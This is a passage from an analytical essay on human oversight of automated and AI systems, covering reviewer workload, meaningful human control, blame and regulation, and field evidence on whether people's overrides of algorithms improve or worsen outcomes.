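Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies and expect no single one to be enough. Some would make people think before they approve. A user might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Others save the user's attention for decisions that need it by letting the agent act alone within fixed limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions for the user to review together.

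The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to maintain their skills, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of a shift. It also recommends training people to notice when their attention is flagging. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and divide long periods of supervision among several people. The person who approves the work should have the expertise to judge it, no stake in its approval, and no output targets that penalize careful checking.

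The remaining group measures the checking itself. If reviewers approve as much as before in less time, they may have stopped reading. An employer can also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers find them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect if reviewers couldn't tell afterwards which mistakes were tests, so employers should probably tell them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

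Mitchell and colleagues then answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects the person to authorize it. They also point to users who report struggling to pay attention, and they doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The difference from search engines is real, but it would take long-term studies, not just current reports, to show whether users will keep struggling.

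Another objection is that better explanations and records of what agents do will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, but argues that users seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or encourage misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for an overlong session or a reviewer's lack of expertise. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how much a good interface could help a rested and competent reviewer, the person Shneiderman designs for.

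The last objection is that developers will eventually align AI systems so well with what people want that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that safety rules already require oversight. They add that training on people's preferences can't reliably correct an agent when people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Even if supervision did become unnecessary, that would not mean people still had control.

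### A reviewer with time for one decision in ten

Even a skilled and attentive person can miss most of a system's errors if it makes decisions faster than they can check them. Suppose a system makes 600 decisions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, while a reviewer can properly check 60 an hour. The system makes six errors an hour. If the reviewer picks decisions at random and recognizes every error they look at, they catch an average of 0.6 errors an hour and miss 5.4. In slightly more than half of all hours, they find no errors at all.

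The reviewer could instead glance at all 600 decisions for six seconds each. That would catch more errors than the careful random checks only if the reviewer spotted more than one in ten of the errors. Glancing might work for misspelt names, but probably not for loan decisions.

Improving the system reduces the number of errors but doesn't make the reviewer better at finding them. With an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would catch one error in about 17 hours, after checking roughly a thousand decisions. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, which illustrates Endsley's conundrum.

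Aiming the checks at risky cases changes the result much more. Suppose software flags 60 decisions an hour, for example because they are unusual or because a second program disagrees with them. The reviewer can then catch only those of the six errors that are among the flagged decisions.

| Choice of 60 decisions to check | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6 | 5.4 |
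| Flags that cover half of the errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Flags that cover 80% of the errors | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Flags that cover 5% of the errors | 0.3 | 5.7 |

The last row could occur if the system flagged only its low-confidence decisions but made most of its errors in high-confidence ones. The reviewer would then catch more errors by ignoring the flags and choosing at random which decisions to review.

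Flags can also reflect how much harm an error would do. If the 60 flagged decisions include every irreversible one, the reviewer may catch few errors and still prevent most of the serious damage. The system can wait for an answer on those 60 and carry on with the others, whereas waiting for a proper check of all 600 would slow it to a tenth of its speed.

The reviewer also needs to find out what the flags miss. Suppose the flags cover half of the errors, and the reviewer spends 50 checks an hour on flagged decisions and 10 on a random sample of the rest. The reviewer then catches 2.5 errors an hour among the flagged decisions, down from 3, and finds one in the random sample only about once every 18 hours. But without the random checks, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the flags cover half of the errors or nearly all of them.

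## What an override needs in order to be meaningful

A reviewer who has time to check only one decision in ten can still overrule any of the ten. That reviewer formally has complete control, but most of the errors get through. A manager who writes the rules a system applies, meanwhile, controls it without ever operating it. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore take a third position in the dispute between Shneiderman and his critics. They argue that control depends on whether the people, the machine and the organization around them meet certain conditions, not on how many controls the product has.

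The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and says it still has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to use in legislation. Its purpose is clearer. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the kind that avoids "responsibility gaps", situations in which a machine does harm and no one is morally responsible.

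### Responding to reasons and answering for results

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to direct what happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it could respond to good reasons and was their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process fails to respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result,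 because they chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

The first is tracking, which means that what the system does must vary with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. A good record doesn't prove this, because tracking also depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that had never failed to tell wolves from huskies. It was only detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

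The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both parts, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

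Neither condition mentions an override. On this account, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under human control if planners gave it a separate lane. The paper concludes that high levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility". Shneiderman would agree, but he relies mainly on the interface to keep people in control, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also rely on roads, rules and training.

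A system can pass this test without being under its user's control, because the reasons it tracks can belong to a designer or a legislator instead. An airbag seems to meet both conditions, since it responds to crashes as its engineers intended and they can answer for it, yet the driver has no say once the crash begins. Under this account, a crude weapon is also under meaningful human control even if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, as long as it does what the commander wanted. Tracking and tracing can therefore establish that someone is in control of a product, but a designer who wants that person to be the user needs a further test.

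### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person whose job is to watch the system. They assume that the main purpose of this job is to reduce risk, and argue that the person can do it effectively only if they have all of the following:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organization routinely ignores.
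- Knowledge, which the paper calls "epistemic access": they know enough about the system, the risk and the likely results of stepping in.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

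According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one with the right intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and the task determines how much of each a person needs. A stop button may be enough for a worker beside a factory robot, while an admissions officer has to be able to set aside the software's ranking.

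An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that the conditions affect one another. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. These findings don't show how well overseers perform, but people who can't change an outcome may well have little reason to learn about it.

### A loan refusal with a human reviewer

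Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications and refuse those below a cut-off. A reviewer must either confirm each refusal or approve the loan. One applicant is a nurse who missed three payments two years ago while she was in hospital and has paid on time since. The bank wants to lend to people who are likely to repay, and its managers would agree that missing payments because of illness is a weaker warning sign than missing them because of overspending.

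We can test for tracking by imagining a second applicant who has the same record as the nurse but did overspend. If the program gives both the same score, it isn't responding to a difference that the bank considers relevant. But the system also includes the reviewer, so it can still pass if the nurse's explanation reaches the reviewer and can change the result. That depends on the four conditions.

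Causal power is probably in place. The bank should still check that the approval button isn't a pseudo-option, which it would be if a later automatic check refused the loan again. A working button is easy to build and test.

Knowledge is likely to fail first. If the reviewer's screen shows the score and the three missed payments but not the reason for them, the reviewer can't see that anything is wrong. To fix this, the bank has to collect explanations from applicants, teach reviewers what the program leaves out, and give them time to read, all of which costs more than adding a button. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to time pressure, and count 14 that affect knowledge but only five that affect causal power. The list is illustrative and can't show how often each condition fails, but it suggests that there are many more ways for an overseer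 to lack knowledge than to lack causal power.

Suppose the bank now puts the nurse's letter on the screen. A reviewer who sees the low score first may notice mainly the parts of the letter that fit it. Sterz and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues, suggest having reviewers decide before they see the score. Self-control could also fail if the reviewer spends all day confirming refusals that are nearly always correct.

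Even an informed and alert reviewer may have the wrong incentives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to both prevent unfair hiring decisions and pick only the best candidates. A loan reviewer whose bonus depends on few borrowers defaulting has a similar conflict. Reviewers may also confirm refusals they doubt if the bank demands a written report for each approval but none for a refusal. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

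Tracing can fail in the same way as with the weapon. The statistician who built the program knows that it ignores the reasons for missed payments, but expects the reviewer to consider them. The reviewer accepts responsibility for refusals, but believes that the program has taken everything into account. The bank could close the gap by making one credit manager learn what the program leaves out and answer for the cut-off. That manager would have real control over the general pattern of refusals without reading any of them, but the nurse would still need someone to look at her case.

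### Blame without control

A reviewer who never saw the letter lacks one of the conditions of responsibility, but the bank may blame them anyway. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this is a common result of putting a person beside a complex machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who serves as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

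One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. Their override worked, but it made the accident worse because they had causal power without knowledge. Early news reports attributed the accident mainly to human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor if people hadn't failed.

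Elish finds a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while Uber's software drove. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This case is less clear than Three Mile Island because police said she had been streaming a television show, so she may deserve some of the blame, though she could still have received too much of it.

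The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Her evidence comes from a handful of well-known accidents, so it shows how blame gets misplaced but not how often.

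### Rules that can excuse a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests that they can't. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can justify adopting a dubious program by saying that an official will check its output, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that official when the program goes wrong.

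Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after getting approval through a democratic public review.

The first step of Green's argument depends on how good people's overrides are, which is an empirical question. But his point about legitimacy could hold even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose the bank's directors would never let the loan program run alone, and accept it only because a reviewer confirms each refusal. If the reviewer catches one wrongful refusal in ten, the directors have approved a system nearly as bad as the one they would have rejected. The argument is much weaker if the program is good enough to use alone, because the directors would then accept it without the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues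 warn against both dismissing human oversight and requiring it without saying what makes it effective.

A common reply to Green is that removing the human also removes a route of appeal. The nurse needs someone who can read a letter from her hospital and change the decision. Appeals also address the condition that failed first in the loan example, because the applicant identifies the case and supplies the missing fact.

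This is a good reason for the bank to keep a person who hears appeals, but not to have one confirm every refusal, and it could drop that step. Appeals will miss some mistakes too. Some applicants won't know that the program made a mistake or won't have time to contest it, and someone who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to complain until they can't repay it. The person hearing the appeal also needs knowledge, time and the authority to disagree, or the appeal becomes another pseudo-option.

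### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to turning these conditions into law. The Act treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the loan program would fall under Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to do the following:

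- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its final adoption, find that these provisions cover causal power, knowledge and self-control but contain almost nothing about intentions. They also note that Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but doesn't mention its input. That omission matters for the nurse, whose problem is a fact that was never entered into the system. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts and standards bodies will have to work out what "effectively" means case by case.

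Lenders have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as credit scoring. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed these duties when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

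Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the nurse can give her side, contest the refusal, and demand that a person intervene.

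Under European regulators' guidance, which Green discusses, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

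The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test in statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, but organizations must tell people about significant ones and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Those limits would probably apply if the bank fed hospital records into its program to help the nurse, which is one reason to have a person read her letter instead.

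Of the three laws, only the AI Act clearly presupposes that extensive automation and human control are compatible. Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk systems however much they automate, which would make little sense if automation ruled out oversight. This is no evidence that the legislators are right, since they can require something that turns out to be impossible. Not everyone reads the Act that way, either. In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 58 papers on the Act, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) still write of finding a "balance" between automation and human control.

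The GDPR and the UK Act don't need the assumption. Both apply extra safeguards if no person took a real part in the decision. The UK instruction to consider profiling hints at a trade-off, since a bank that relies more on profiling may find it harder to show that its reviewer's part was meaningful. However, both laws let a machine make the whole decision in some cases and a person reconsider it afterwards, which combines full automation with later human control. That control belongs to the bank's staff. The nurse can object to the refusal and require someone to reconsider it, but none of these laws lets her override it herself.

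## Whether users' overrides make results worse

A bank employee who reconsiders the program's refusal of the nurse's loan may correct a mistake, but may also approve a loan that the program was right to refuse. Some critics of user control think that people spoil good decisions so often that they should have less power to change them. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020), a workshop paper about AI models, argues more mildly that giving users control may be dangerous unless they properly understand how the model works.

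### When an override helps

Overrides improve a system's results only if they correct more errors than they cause. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Its users override 100 of its answers, correcting 30 errors and replacing 70 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 910 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 91%, even though the users caught 30 of the system's 50 errors.

Now suppose that users can override only the cases that the system marks as uncertain. They fix 25 errors and change 15 correct answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 96%. With this restriction, they fix five fewer errors but also introduce 55 fewer.

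The users in the first example aren't bad at spotting errors. They override 60% of the wrong answers and only about 7% of the right ones, so they are about eight times as likely to override an answer if it is wrong. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so eight times isn't enough. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, overrides help only when:

(share of wrong answers that users override) ÷ (share of right answers that users override) > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

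For a system that is right 80% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 4, and the same users would raise its accuracy to about 86%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. Users' overrides can therefore start making results worse because the system has improved, even if the users are as skilled and attentive as before.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but often they aren't. In the first example, the overrides would still be worthwhile if the benefit of correcting an error were more than 2.3 times the harm of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

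The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether they help. If doctors dismiss nine out of ten drug warnings from a hospital's software, the doctors may be careless or most of the warnings may be pointless. To find out, someone has to compare the dismissed warnings with the patients' records.

### Merchants who change stock decisions

In their 2020 paper *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a tool that made decisions from sales data. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A plausible reason is that newer products have little sales history for the tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of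 the market matters more.

A more recent experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops could change the forecasts that feed an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the automation ran without their intervention. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so those products are unlikely to account for the whole gain.

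The results of the two experiments may differ because the merchants stepped in at different points. When merchants correct a forecast, they add what they know about demand but still let the algorithm calculate the stock. If so, the results support Shneiderman's view that a good design can combine extensive automation with real control. But the experiments may also have differed in their software, products and merchants. A retailer could test this by randomly choosing which merchants can change the forecasts and which can change the final stock decisions.

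Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits, so whether an override counts as a mistake can depend on which of the two is measured. A merchant who overestimates demand makes the forecast less accurate, but stocking an extra part may cost less than losing a sale.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) found that supermarket managers improved on an automated ordering system by moving orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales that better-stocked shelves could bring, but the managers did. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it outperformed the managers by spreading the work more evenly with a similar amount of stock. So overrides can be valuable evidence of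 what a system leaves out, even if a later version no longer needs them.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a brief, undated research summary, describes a similar pattern at a large retailer but gives no figures. Managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or a lot of uncertainty, but could make forecasts worse when facing pressure from stakeholders or the wrong incentives.

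### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because turnover was a major cost and the median worker left after 99 days.

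The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of hires. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was 6–7% shorter. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and these data gave no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

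The study was observational, so something other than the managers' judgement might explain the result. For example, a manager might hire a yellow applicant only because every green one had turned down an offer, and the data don't include offers. But Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and the second difference is too uncertain to rely on.

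The study compares managers with one another, not with a machine that hires by itself. It also found that introducing the test increased the time people stayed by about 25%, even though managers could still overrule it. The managers who overruled it most often benefited least. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying the result to all hiring. The jobs were simple and involved no teamwork, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

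### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

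It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers could use those defendants' behaviour to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released everyone below that score.

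They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they compared the judge's choices with the 85% the algorithm rated safest. This measured how well judges chose whom to release, regardless of how lenient or strict they were.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of an algorithm increased the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than a random draw. The remaining 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

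The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's information in much the same way and overrode it about equally often. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. In a survey, the weaker judges placed much more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasized mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

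The estimates are too imprecise to reliably identify the better judges, so they can't be used to let only those judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the algorithm omits.

Judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The findings are strong evidence that hurried overrides based on a written report can do harm, but they don't show how judges would do if they had time to investigate.

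Research on doctors is also mixed, as Angelova and colleagues summarize it. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. This suggests that departures from guidelines are not usually just mistakes.

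### People who have the final say over AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, so comparing the combination with the AI alone shows roughly how people's overrides changed the results.

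The numbers in parentheses are Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people's overrides made results worse on one task and better on another. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified pictures of birds, each time with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 1,000 reviews they made 40 more of the AI's answers wrong than they corrected. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 1,000 pictures they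 corrected 170 more answers than they made wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain why someone who struggles to recognize a fake review also struggles to recognize when the AI has misjudged a review. This is a problem for the usual advice to keep a person in charge of difficult decisions, because the people who most need the AI's help may be the least able to correct it.

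The results also depended on the task. When people chose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though this could be chance because there were only 34 results. Shneiderman's favourite example, the phone camera, is closer to the creative tasks, while loans, hiring and bail are choices between fixed options. This may partly explain why he and his critics find such different examples persuasive.

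All of these experiments predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026. AI has improved greatly since then, so it is probably now better than people at more of the tasks researchers would study. If the pattern still holds, giving people the final say would reduce accuracy in more cases than it did then. But the newer models are also much more useful for creative work, where combining people and AI looked more promising.

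### A model of when AI does better alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how giving someone more information can make their decisions worse, even though they could ignore it. In the paper's model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, and the person may already have some of the AI's clues. The person treats the AI's estimate as if it came from entirely separate evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect.

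A recruiter might notice that an applicant types slowly and then see a low score from a test that includes typing speed. If the recruiter takes the score as confirmation and marks the applicant down further, the recruiter counts the slow typing twice, because the score already includes it.

The model describes the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* the precision of the person's own information, and *a* that of the AI's. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then:

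- person alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *a*)
- person with AI: 1 ÷ *T* + 2*λa* ÷ *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when the person and the AI have no clues in common. The table shows values for *p* = 1, *h* = 1 and an overlap of 60%. The last column is for an ideal user who fully accounts for the overlap. Lower numbers are better.

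| Precision of AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes the ordinary user's estimates slightly worse, because it adds little new information and repeats a lot of what the user already knows. A moderately good AI improves the user's estimates, and the combination is more accurate than either the user or the AI alone. With a strong AI, the user still does better than without it, but the AI's answer would be more accurate if the user left it unchanged. At this amount of overlap, the combination is best only when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.21.

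The range of AI ability in which the combination is best depends on the overlap. When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, although a good enough AI still does better alone. When it is above 75%, the combination isn't best at any level of AI ability for a person with these values. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do better than the combination if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

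That conclusion depends on the condition about people. The ideal user in the last column beats the AI in every row, though only by a small margin when the AI is strong. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to allow for shared evidence, designing interfaces that help them do so, and building AI that focuses on what people miss. They haven't yet measured the overlap in real jobs, and the model includes only one kind of mistake, so it wouldn't capture, for example, a judge who overreacts to someone else's crime.

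The model also shows how valuable separate information can be. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the patient has about a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance is about 83%. If both looked at the same scan, the second flag would raise the chance by much less.

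### Better designs and limits on overrides

Shneiderman would say that many bad overrides are failures of design, and there is some support for this. In *Who decides?*, written for the Minneapolis Fed, McKay (2025) notes that judges made different bail decisions when they received a recommendation as well as a risk prediction, even though the prediction was the same. How a product presents its output can therefore affect what people do with it. A bail report could, for instance, show how little an out-of-state address predicts.

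But the evidence doesn't support blaming the interface for most mistakes. In the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, people used the same interface for both tasks, but they made the AI's results worse on the reviews and much better on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explaining the AI's answers or showing how confident it was made no significant difference on average. The results varied so much between experiments that some designs may have worked well, but designers should test whether an explanation reduces bad overrides before relying on it.

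Another remedy is to leave people the power to override but limit it. A company could do this in several ways:

- By case: people can override only where the system is uncertain, or where they are likely to know more, as the merchants seemed to with growing products.
- By number: each person can make only so many exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues suggest this for hiring and cite theoretical work by Frankel (2017), who showed that a cap is the best policy under some conditions.
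- By size: a merchant can raise or lower an order by up to 20%, say, but needs a colleague's agreement to go further.
- By danger: an interlock blocks only the most harmful actions, as on the painkiller pump.

Suppose a cap allows the users who reduced accuracy to 91% to make only 40 overrides instead of 100. If 30% of those are still corrections, they fix 12 errors and spoil 28 right answers, and accuracy is 93.4%. The cap has reduced the damage, but accuracy would be higher still with no overrides. A cap can raise accuracy above the system's own only if it leads people to save their overrides for the cases they are surest about, and if they are right about those cases.

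Limiting overrides to uncertain cases can raise accuracy above the system's own, as it did in the example at 96%. The gain depends on how many of the errors are in the cases the system marks, as with the flags that guided the busy reviewer's checks. An interlock doesn't need to identify errors in general, but it won't prevent a large number of small mistakes.

Every limit also hinders people who override well. A strict cap on the bail judges' overrides would improve most of their decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. Hoffman and colleagues add that managers may become demoralized if they lose discretion. Since none of these experiments compared different limits on the same task, companies have little evidence about which kind to choose.

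### Overrides that aren't about accuracy

People may have good reasons to want control over a system even if their overrides make it less accurate. A judge can be wrong about whether a defendant will return to court. Rejecting a recommended film and picking another is different, because the film is for the user's enjoyment and the user's choice is part of what makes the result right. People may also care about making the choice themselves, whatever the result.

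Many decisions involve both a prediction and a choice of goals. Bail decisions are simpler in the US city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, judges can pursue several aims, so a judge who departs from a risk score may be giving weight to something the score leaves out. Evaluating the judge only by later arrests would then count a difference in values as an error.

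Questions of value can often be separated from predictions. In the bail study, how many defendants to release is largely a question of values, because it means weighing the freedom of people who may be innocent against the risk of new crimes. Which defendants are the safest to release is a prediction, and the algorithm made it better than most of the judges did. A court could let people decide how many defendants to release and use the algorithm to rank them, with exceptions for relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. People would have less control over individual cases but would still control the policy.

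The case for letting people make their own mistakes is strongest when they bear the consequences. A user who overrides a good film recommendation may waste an evening, but when a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release someone, the defendant goes to jail.

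## Whether seldom-used controls are worth having

If people rarely override an automated product, bad overrides do little damage, but it is also less clear why people need the power to override it. Shneiderman responds to critics who say that few users will learn or use a product's controls, so designers may as well leave them out. The critics' argument has some force, because each control costs money to build and test, and takes up space on a screen or panel, which makes the other controls harder to find.

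However, a low usage rate doesn't show why people seldom use a control. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different responses from the designer.

| Why people don't use the control | Evidence that would point to this reason | What the designer should do |
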